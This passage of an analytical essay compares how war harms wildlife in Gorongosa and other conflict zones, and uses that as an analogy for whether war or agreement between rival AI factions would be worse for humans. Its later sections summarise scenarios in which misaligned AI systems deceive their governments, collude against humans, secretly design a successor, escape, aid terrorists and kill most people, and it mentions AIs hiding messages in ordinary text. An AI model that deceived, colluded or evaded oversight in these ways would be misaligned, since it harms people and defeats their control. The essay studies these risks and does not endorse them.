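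He calculated how fast each population had grown or shrunk between counts, and used databases of armed conflicts to find how often there had been fighting in the area. He and Robert Pringle then compared conflict frequency with other possible causes of decline, such as drought, mining, corruption and park size.

"Warfare and wildlife declines in Africa's protected areas" (Nature, 2018) found that conflict frequency predicted population trends among large wild herbivores better than any other variable in the analysis. Populations were stable on average in peacetime, but one year of conflict in every 20 to 50 was enough to put them into decline. In the areas with the most conflict, they almost always shrank.

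Princeton Alumni Weekly reports that each additional year of conflict per decade added about 2 percentage points to the yearly rate at which wildlife populations declined. At that rate, a population with conflict in half of all years would shrink by about 10 per cent a year and lose 65 per cent in a decade. AP's *African elephant, hippo, rhino populations shrink in wartime* gives a loss of 35 per cent in each year of conflict for the areas with the most frequent fighting. Extending the first figure to a place at war every year gives only 20 per cent, so the size of the effect in the worst places is unclear.

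The number of people who died in the fighting made no detectable difference to wildlife populations. Daskin took this as a sign that most of the harm came from the poverty and weak institutions that follow a war. Complete collapse of a population was rare, and AP reports only six cases, including the giraffes in a Ugandan park between 1983 and 1995.

The study shows a correlation, and wars may be more common in places where wildlife would have declined anyway. Greg Carr, an American philanthropist who funds conservation in Mozambique, told AP that he blamed poverty more than war. Daskin and Pringle found no significant effect from the measures of development and governance they tested. This counts against Carr's view, though such measures may miss poverty around a particular park. The study also had no data for places where nobody had counted the animals at least twice, and wars make counting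 harder.

### Gorongosa

Gorongosa National Park in central Mozambique has unusually good records of the collapse and recovery of its large mammals. *War-induced collapse and asymmetric recovery of large-mammal populations in Gorongosa National Park* (Stalmans, Massad and colleagues, 2019) compares aerial counts from before and after the civil war of 1977 to 1992. Before the war, nine large plant-eating species together weighed about 9,300 kilograms per square kilometre, slightly more than estimates for the Serengeti at the time. By the mid-1990s the figure had fallen by 96 per cent.

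Government soldiers and rebels both hunted in the park, and ivory helped pay for the war. The carcasses surveyors saw in 1994 were old, which suggests that most of the buffalo, elephants and hippos had died before 1990. According to Princeton University, people displaced by the war went on killing animals for years after it ended.

The table's pre-war numbers come from *Anthropogenically driven spatial niche partitioning in a large herbivore assemblage*, *The Primates of Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique* and Gorongosa National Park. The low points come from the park, Princeton University and National Geographic, and the last column comes from Stalmans and Peel (2020), *Aerial wildlife count of the Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique, November 2020*.

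| Animal | Before the war | After the war | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo | About 6,000 | 15 | 1,221 |
| Wildebeest | About 6,000 | About 12 | 815 |
| Zebra | About 2,000 | Fewer than 100 | 44 |
| Waterbuck (a large antelope) | About 3,000 | No reliable count | 52,313 |
| Lion | About 200 | 6 | At least 42 |

The low points are rough estimates, because the first two surveys after the war covered only 4 to 7 per cent of the valley where most of the animals lived. The 2020 count covered 58 per cent of the park.

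By 2018 the total weight of the nine species was back to about 95 per cent of its pre-war level, but the mix of animals had changed. Waterbuck had risen from about 4 per cent of the weight before the war to more than 74 per cent. Stalmans and colleagues could not explain this, but they suggest that more waterbuck may have survived because they can live all year on the floodplain, which people cannot reach for many months and which has few trees for hunters to tie snares to.

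Most of the growth came from survivors breeding after people began to protect them again. Carr's foundation joined the Mozambican government in restoring the park in 2004. Rangers confiscated 12,363 snares and 317 steel traps in 2015 and 2016. People also brought in 465 animals of seven species, including 210 buffalo and 180 wildebeest. *Gorongosa Aerial Wildlife Count 2014* (2014) recorded 535 elephants. The park had 873 ten years later, when it counted a record 110,513 large animals, according to Club of Mozambique.

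Predators did worse. A few lions survived, but leopards, hyenas and wild dogs all but disappeared. Daskin and Pringle explain that 1,000 kilograms of prey support only about 15 kilograms of predators, so predators are rare to begin with. They also go hungry when hunters kill their prey, and die in snares set for other animals. Park staff had to bring wild dogs back from South Africa.

### How war reaches animals

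War broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1996, and armed militias reached Garamba National Park within a year. According to Deccan Herald, half of the park's elephants, two-thirds of its buffalo and three-quarters of its hippos disappeared in three months. Soldiers, refugees and local people needed meat, guns were easier to get, and ivory could pay for more fighting. The conservationist Kes Hillman-Smith said that the greatest losses came when foreign support ended and patrols stopped. Garamba had the last 31 wild northern white rhinos when the war began. Only two northern white rhinos now survive, both females in captivity in Kenya.

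Ivory poaching also reached deep forests. Beyers, Hart and colleagues found in *Resource Wars and Conflict Ivory* (2011) that elephant numbers in another Congolese reserve fell by nearly half around the time of the civil war.

Some animals have been killed, as human hostages are, because other people valued them. Daskin and Pringle describe how charcoal producers controlled by local militias killed mountain gorillas in Virunga National Park, hoping to destabilise the park and have it dismantled.

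Armies also destroy habitat. American aircraft sprayed more than 70 million litres of herbicide over southern Vietnam between 1961 and 1971 to strip the forests that hid enemy fighters and to ruin crops. A 1974 report by the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the spraying had killed about 36 per cent of the region's mangroves. The Americans wanted nothing from the animals that lived there. They killed the trees because the trees were in the way, and an AI faction indifferent to people might clear a city for the same reason.

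On 6 June 2023 an explosion destroyed the Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine. Russian troops controlled the dam, but Russia denies responsibility. The flood drowned people and animals downstream, and a reservoir of more than 2,000 square kilometres drained. In 2025 Oleksandra Shumilova and colleagues estimated in the journal *Science* that the exposed mud could hold about 83,000 tonnes of toxic heavy metals. But they expected the river's old floodplain to regain about 80 per cent of its lost ecological functions within five years. Soviet engineers had flooded that land in the 1950s to create the reservoir, so the explosion also reversed some peacetime damage.

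### When war spares nature and peace harms it

Fishing in the North Sea largely stopped during the Second World War because navies took over the trawlers and laid mines. Doug Beare and colleagues (2010) found that older cod, haddock and whiting became more plentiful as a result. The gains disappeared after the fleets returned.

A halt in fishing can help some fish and harm others. At the Adriatic port of Fiume, sharks and their relatives made up about 12 per cent of the catch in 1914 and 36 per cent in 1918. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with a model in which fishing kills both predators and prey, so when it stops, the predators multiply and the average number of prey falls. Similarly, a truce between AI factions might help one group of people and expose another to a stronger neighbour.

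The best-known refuge on land is the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, a strip about 4 kilometres wide that has kept out farmers and builders since 1953. Rare cranes, black bears and wild goats live there. The threat of war protects them, as the zone has seen little fighting. In Zimbabwe, elephant numbers grew during the war of the 1970s, reportedly because the countryside was too dangerous even for poachers. Land mines can also create refuges by keeping out hunters and settlers, according to *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa*. But civil wars also weaken the institutions that protect wildlife and make automatic weapons much easier to get, so animals outside such refuges may be worse off.

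In Colombia, armed groups forced people in some areas to keep up to 30 per cent of the forest standing, to hide fighters and coca fields. The largest rebel group, the FARC, made peace with the government in 2016 and left. Fires in protected areas it had controlled increased by 600 per cent from 2017 to 2018, as people moved in to farm, raise cattle and claim land.

Official figures show that Colombia lost about 124,000 hectares of forest in 2015 and 220,000 in 2017. By 2023 the loss had fallen to 79,000, so the increase that came with peace did not last. Daskin and Pringle judge that the war's effects on forests varied from place to place but were negative on balance, because people cleared land for coca, cattle and mines. Across the tropics, forests in conflict areas disappeared two to four times as fast as those in peaceful areas between 1992 and 2015, although the comparison did not account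 for differences in population or access.

Hunting and land clearing have different long-term effects, which a simple model can show. Ecologists often write the yearly change in a population as

*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

where *N* is the number of animals, *r* is their maximum growth rate and *K* is the number the land can feed. Suppose that 1,000 antelope with an *r* of 0.2 live on land that can feed 1,000. If a war kills 950 of them, *K* stays the same, and the herd returns to 900 in about 26 years. If farms take 95 per cent of the land, *K* falls to 50, and the herd stays at 50 for as long as the farms remain.

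Pringle and Goncalves (2022) describe war as devastating for many wildlife populations but also as a barrier to large-scale land clearing, which leaves room for the animals to return. Peaceful expansion can therefore harm bystanders more than fighting does. An AI industry that covered the world's farmland, for example, would reduce the number of people the Earth could support (*K*).

The 2018 study of Africa does not contradict this, because it covered only protected areas, where the law already limited farming in peacetime. Peace was good for wildlife on land set aside for it, but conditions outside Gorongosa were very different. In 2000, eight years after the civil war, surveyors flew 337 kilometres of lines north of the park and saw only one animal from the nine large species. Stalmans and colleagues attributed the scarcity to hunting and farming.

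### What carries over to humans

Hunting for meat was a major cause of these declines, and the hunters were often victims of the war themselves. AI systems would not hunt for food, but if a war between AI factions cut off food and electricity, hungry people might rob and kill each other even though neither faction attacked them.

Of the ways war harms wildlife, the collapse of protection is the most likely to also harm people in wars between AI systems. People depend on hospitals, police and food deliveries much as Gorongosa's animals depended on rangers. If the pattern in African wildlife held for humans, repeated small wars between AI factions could do great harm even with few human deaths in the fighting.

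People can also see a war coming and leave, but this helps only if they have somewhere safe to go. *Landscape of fear*, a modelling study of conflict in stateless societies, found that flight alone could cause large and lasting falls in population, because people abandon dangerous areas and crowd into safer ones, where food and other resources run short. A war that dimmed the sun or shut down power grids everywhere would leave no safer area to flee to.

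Unlike animals, people can bargain. The Greeks had a government in exile and supporters in Washington who pressed for food shipments, while elephants depend entirely on humans who choose to speak for them. People would lose some of this advantage if they had nothing that either AI faction wanted.

People can also resist, by sabotaging machines or hiding food. Resistance might make an AI faction keep away, as danger kept poachers out of the Zimbabwean bush, but it might also make the faction see bystanders as enemies worth killing.

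The recovery in Gorongosa is less encouraging for humans than it looks. Ecologists can call a herd restored when its numbers return, but for people each death matters even if the population recovers. Humans also breed slowly. On the same model, a human population with a maximum growth rate of 3 per cent a year would need about 170 years to return to 90 per cent of its old size after losing 95 per cent of its members.

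Humans also helped wildlife recover after wars. In Rwanda's Akagera National Park, lions had disappeared by 2001. People brought in seven in 2015 and two more in 2017, and at least 70 live there now, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Human survivors of a war among AIs could rebuild much on their own, since they would have tools and knowledge that lions lack. But if an AI faction controlled the land and the power supply, they would need its permission. A faction that cared only slightly about humans might give it only on its own terms, much as people keep Akagera's lions behind an electric fence and fit each one with a collar that reports its position every hour.

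## Whether war or agreement among AI systems is worse for humans

In Colombia, peace opened forests to settlers whom the war had kept out. Peace between AI factions could similarly harm people if fear of each other had kept the factions from expanding into places where people live.

### One system or several

Goldstein is more hopeful about rivalry in a draft paper with another philosopher, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. They argue that several superintelligent systems would probably be safer for humans than one.

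In one thought experiment, each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that the winner is on humanity's side. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and those could protect people. Humans might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

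If each system independently has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent with ten systems and 88 per cent with twenty. But developers use similar methods and train on similar data, so their systems may go wrong in similar ways. In the extreme case, either all the systems share human values or none do, and the chance that at least one does stays at 10 per cent however many there are.

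The friendly systems might also be too weak to help. If they have a tenth of the total strength and the others unite against them, the contest function gives them 10 per cent of the prize when *r* is 1 and about 1 per cent when *r* is 2.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry most about persistent conflict, such as "long-term ineffectual warfare", which could make humanity a "civilian casualty" even if many systems were friendly. They do not estimate how likely this is, and they accept that it might be likely enough to make a single winner safer. Suppose humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving if several systems live in peace, no chance if conflict persists, and a 10 per cent chance under a single winner. Several systems are then safer if persistent conflict is less than 80 per cent likely.

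The result depends heavily on that 10 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat a lone winner as safe only if it shares human values, but Greenblatt thinks even slight care for people would probably be enough, which puts the chance of a safe winner nearer 68 per cent. Several systems would then be worse than one in this example even if they never fought. But Greenblatt's figure only measures whether people stay alive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also want people to keep some power, and a lone winner that cared only slightly about them might leave them none.

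### Whether cooperation would include people

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave another reason for hope in a December 2025 talk. He argued that competition tends to produce cooperation, because a group that works together can beat individuals who do not. He thinks human friendship, and anger at people who cheat, evolved for this reason, and that AI systems might develop something similar. They would need roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, and repeated dealings in which they remembered who had cheated.

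AI systems might cooperate better than people do, since they could inspect each other's thoughts and never forget a betrayal. If someone built a system whose goal was to turn the world into paper clips, the others would have a strong reason to unite against it.

Millidge also described how this could fail. One system might become stronger than all the others together. A system obsessed with paper clips and another obsessed with staplers would have little to trade. Systems might also merge, and he thinks it quite possible that they would all become a single mind. He said he had no good answers about what people should do, but suggested aligning as many systems as possible and connecting human brains to computers so that people could take part.

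Some readers doubted that cooperation among AI systems would extend to humans. One pointed out that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead.

Powerful enemies often cooperate against someone weaker. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* attributes this to how easily the powerful can talk to each other. In its main example, two industrial nations want a tribe's land. They hate each other, so the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other. But the two nations meet far more often than either meets the tribe, so they both find out about the scheme, and each can offer the other something better than the tribe can.

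AI systems could negotiate much faster than colonial governments did. They might also hide messages in ordinary text or design a joint successor that combined their goals. People could not join such a deal as equals if they did not know how to write their own values into the successor or check that someone else had done so.

The first reply to the post objected that AI systems that partly shared human values would naturally side with humans, just as democracy had united the Allies in the Second World War. But the Soviet Union was one of the Allies and was not a democracy, which weakens the comparison. A common enemy can unite AI systems with very different goals, and in some cases that enemy could be humanity.

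Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They think humans lose control by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). If they are right, a war among superintelligent systems might change when and how people died, but it would not save them.

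### Agreements in AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several co-authors published AI 2027, a fictional account of the next few years. In both of its endings, American and Chinese AI systems make a deal instead of fighting.

The endings of AI 2027 diverge when a committee of American officials and company leaders decides whether to keep using Agent-4, a system that its researchers suspect is misaligned. In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue, and Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. The Chinese system DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, in a different way, and it and Agent-5 agree to support each other against humans.

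Each system then tells its own government that the other country is building terrible new weapons. Both governments hand over factories and military equipment to keep up. In 2029 they sign a peace treaty under which a new system, Consensus-1, replaces both of the old ones. Consensus-1 is supposed to want both countries to flourish, but the two old systems have secretly designed it to serve their own goals.

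For a while people live in luxury, with a generous basic income and cures for most diseases. Then the robot economy runs out of room. Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, then decides they are too much of an obstacle. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, sends drones after the survivors, and keeps scans of the victims' brains.

By Greenblatt's estimate, sparing people would have taken almost none of the resources of a winner in this position, but Consensus-1 did not care enough to do it. The arms race in the story was largely a pretence, so people could face some of the harms described earlier, such as factories taking land and power, while the AI systems were secretly on good terms.

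In the AI 2027 slowdown ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down. Researchers replace it with systems whose reasoning people can read, and use these to build stronger ones that do what their overseers want. The president at first rejects a deal with China and tries to win the race, although China is hinting at nuclear war. The American system later makes a deal with its weaker, misaligned Chinese rival, which receives resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. Humanity prospers in this ending, though a small committee controls the most powerful AI.

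The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a later story about three rival systems. Agent-4 escapes and offers its services to dozens of governments. It also helps criminal and terrorist groups, partly so that governments will need its protection. Deep-2, a misaligned Chinese system, works with Agent-4. Elara-3, the American system, cares about people.

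Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, and much of that chance depends on getting countries to fight each other. When Iran attacks an American company's data centre and the United States responds with restraint, they offer Elara-3 a deal instead. Under the deal, humans and Elara-3 get the Earth and a quarter of space, Deep-2 gets half of space, and Agent-4 gets the remaining quarter.

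Like faction A in the bargaining model, Elara-3 accepts less than it could win by force because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause.

The deal has other drawbacks for people too. Enforcing it requires switching off about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for the first few months, which throws the economy into disarray. It also requires intrusive surveillance to find hidden data centres and laboratories. The scenario's main author considers it just as plausible that the deal would collapse and a world war would follow. Kokotajlo thought the story a bit too optimistic.

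The stories are not independent evidence that AI systems would prefer deals to war, because the later one took the idea of a joint successor from AI 2027 after its author had tried other endings that ran into problems. They are mainly useful for comparison, because the same kind of bargain leads to extinction when neither side cares about people and to survival when one side does.

### How much the systems care

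The table compares war and agreement for factions that no longer need human workers.

| Who cares about humans | If the factions agree | If the factions fight or race |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing protects people from expansion | Many die as bystanders, but war may delay expansion or make a faction want human allies |
| All care slightly | They probably spare people, perhaps only in shelters | They may not spare people, because holding back could cost them the war |
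| One cares strongly and the other not at all | The caring faction can buy people's safety with part of its share | The caring faction defends people, but its rival may take them hostage |
| All care strongly | People are fairly safe | Many may die by mistake or as a cost of winning, but the winner helps the survivors |

Agreement is better for people in every row except the first. In the second row, it is better because a faction that pauses alone can lose much of its share.

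Even in the other rows, a deal protects people only if its terms cover them. Two factions that cared slightly about people might agree not to attack each other's machines and still race to build factories. The table therefore assumes that such factions agree to limit the race as well as the fighting.

An illustrative calculation shows how much the answer depends on the chance that the factions care about humans. It uses Greenblatt's estimates of an 85 per cent chance that they care slightly and a 20 per cent chance that this care fails, and again assumes that war raises the chance of failure to 60 per cent.

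Those figures leave out the possibility that war might save people from factions that are indifferent to them. The next table includes it and assumes that indifferent factions always kill everyone if they agree. Its fourth column assumes that a war between them would save people 20 per cent of the time.

| Chance that factions care slightly | Survival if they agree | Survival in a war that never saves people from indifferent factions | Survival in a war that saves them 20% of the time | How often war must save them to match agreement |
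|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 68% | 34% | 37% | Impossible |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 20% | 16% | 8% | 24% | 10% |
| 5% | 4% | 2% | 21% | 2% |

If AI systems are more than about 71 per cent likely to care slightly about humans, agreement is better for humans even if war always saves people from indifferent factions. If the likelihood is only 5 per cent, war is better if it saves them just one time in fifty. Someone who shares Greenblatt's view of AI values should therefore hope for agreement, while someone closer to Soares's view has more reason to hope for conflict. A low chance of care makes human survival unlikely whether the systems fight or agree.

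The comparison also depends on how much war raises the rate at which slight care fails to protect people. If that rate rose from 20 to only 30 per cent, war would have to save people from indifferent factions 57 per cent of the time in the top row, and 10 per cent in the second, to match agreement. Greenblatt's 20 per cent also includes some chance of a race, so an agreement that prevented one should be a little better for humans than the table shows.

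No one has measured any of these probabilities, and the calculation covers only survival. People might survive a war but be left living in ruins, or they might live comfortably under an agreement but have no say in their future.

### Short and long wars

Whether a war among AI systems would end quickly depends partly on how far the leader is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model has two systems, and the leader attacks as soon as it can. It ends up alone if

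attack time < defence time + lag

Attack time is how long the leading system needs to prepare an attack, defence time is how long its rival needs to prepare a defence, and lag is how far the rival is behind. If the attack time is 30 days, the lag is 15 days and the defence time is 3 days, the rival is ready on day 18 and both systems survive. If the attack time is 6 days and the lag is 60 days, with the same defence time, the attack comes 57 days before the defence is ready.

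Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for uncertainty about these times. With standard deviations of one to three days, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 per cent in the first example and almost 100 per cent in the second.

A more realistic leader would attack only if it expected to gain. Suppose it values winning at 100, living alongside its rival at 40, and a failed attack at 30. It should attack if its chance of winning is above about 14 per cent. If retaliation made a failed attack worth 0, its chance of winning would have to be above 40 per cent. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the leader is at least 92 per cent sure of winning, so it would attack in both cases.

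More rivals make attacking less attractive. A leader with an independent 92 per cent chance of beating each of ten rivals would have only a 43 per cent chance of beating them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that systems unsure whether they are ahead have more reason to defend themselves than to attack.

A quick victory would end the race, so a winner that cared slightly about people could spare them using few resources. A long war would keep the factions racing and repeatedly damage the services people need. Suppose a short war kills 10 per cent of people at once, while a long one kills 3 per cent of those still alive each year. By the end of its fourth year, the long war has killed more people than the short one, and after twenty years it has killed 46 per cent.

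However, the weapons used could matter more than the length of the war. A pathogen that spread around the world could kill more people in a month than years of limited fighting, and a single day of nuclear strikes could lead to years of famine. A short war is also an advantage only if the winner cares about people. If the winner were indifferent to them, a quick victory would leave it unrestrained sooner.

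Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want more than one AI system to survive, and stronger defences would help with that. But they also worry about persistent conflict, which those defences could produce if the systems could keep damaging each other without any of them winning. Defences would protect bystanders best if they made attacks clearly not worth trying.

### Failed takeovers

With several systems, people may face several attempts to take over the world. Even a failed attempt could kill many people. In the AI Futures Project's story, for example, Agent-4 helps terrorists make viruses that might do so. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, as Agent-4 and Deep-2's does in that story, there is a 52 per cent chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeds.

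Failed attempts can also be warnings. If each one led people to improve their defences enough to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the total risk over seven attempts would be about 19 per cent. In the same story, an AI system's careless change to hospital software kills four patients. Congress then requires companies to let the government test their models and funds research on controlling them.

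People do not always respond well to warnings, and a rival AI system can learn from a failed attack too. It might wait until it is stronger or look for allies. A failed takeover could also do so much damage that the survivors could not defend themselves against the next attempt.

### Whether war buys people time or leverage

A war might give people time by destroying the factions' computers and factories. The delay would depend on how much survived and how fast the factions could rebuild. If each lost 90 per cent of its machines, rebuilding would take about 3.3 doublings. That would be about 3.3 years if their industry doubled every year, but only 3.3 months if it doubled every month.

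The damage would also leave people less able to use the delay. If the war destroyed power stations and chip factories that people also needed, they would have to restore food and water supplies while working out how to control the AI systems. The delay would be most useful if the fighting mainly damaged the factions' own machines and left people with working governments.

Factions might also protect humans in return for something they needed, such as workers, electricity or information about their rivals. There is some historical support for this. In the first half of the eighteenth century, the Haudenosaunee (or Iroquois) nations of north-eastern America mostly stayed neutral between Britain and France, and received trade and gifts from both. Once Britain had conquered French Canada in 1760, it no longer had to compete with France for the support of Native nations, and its commander, Jeffery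 Amherst, cut back the gifts to them.

An agreement between rival AI systems could be worse for humans than a war between them. In 1884 and 1885 the European powers met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory. No African ruler took part. But war between the same powers also hurt Africans, including the carriers who served their armies in East Africa during the First World War.

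Siam, now Thailand, fared better under an agreement. In 1896 Britain and France promised to leave the centre of the country alone, partly because each wanted a buffer between their empires. Siam kept its independence but lost large territories on its borders. Two AI factions might similarly leave a region to humans to keep their own forces apart, even if neither cared about the inhabitants. The region would be safe only as long as both factions found the arrangement useful.

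People would have less to offer AI factions than the Haudenosaunee had to offer Britain and France, especially once robots could do human work. Any leverage people had would probably be greatest early in a war, before the factions had replaced them.

The stronger argument for rivalry is that a faction fighting for survival might accept help from people who controlled computing power. In the AI Futures Project's story, American computing power lets Elara-3 overtake its rivals, which gives people a faction that represents them in negotiations. But Elara-3 already cared about people. An indifferent faction that accepted the same help might abandon its human allies once it had won.

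Rivalry between their countries' AI companies could also give governments a reason to reach their own agreement before the AI systems make one without them. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a proposal for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" so that superintelligence would arrive over many years instead of one. Rodriguez and Cox describe such a proposal, called Plan A, whose authors think there is a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt it or something like it. Even if they do, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent.
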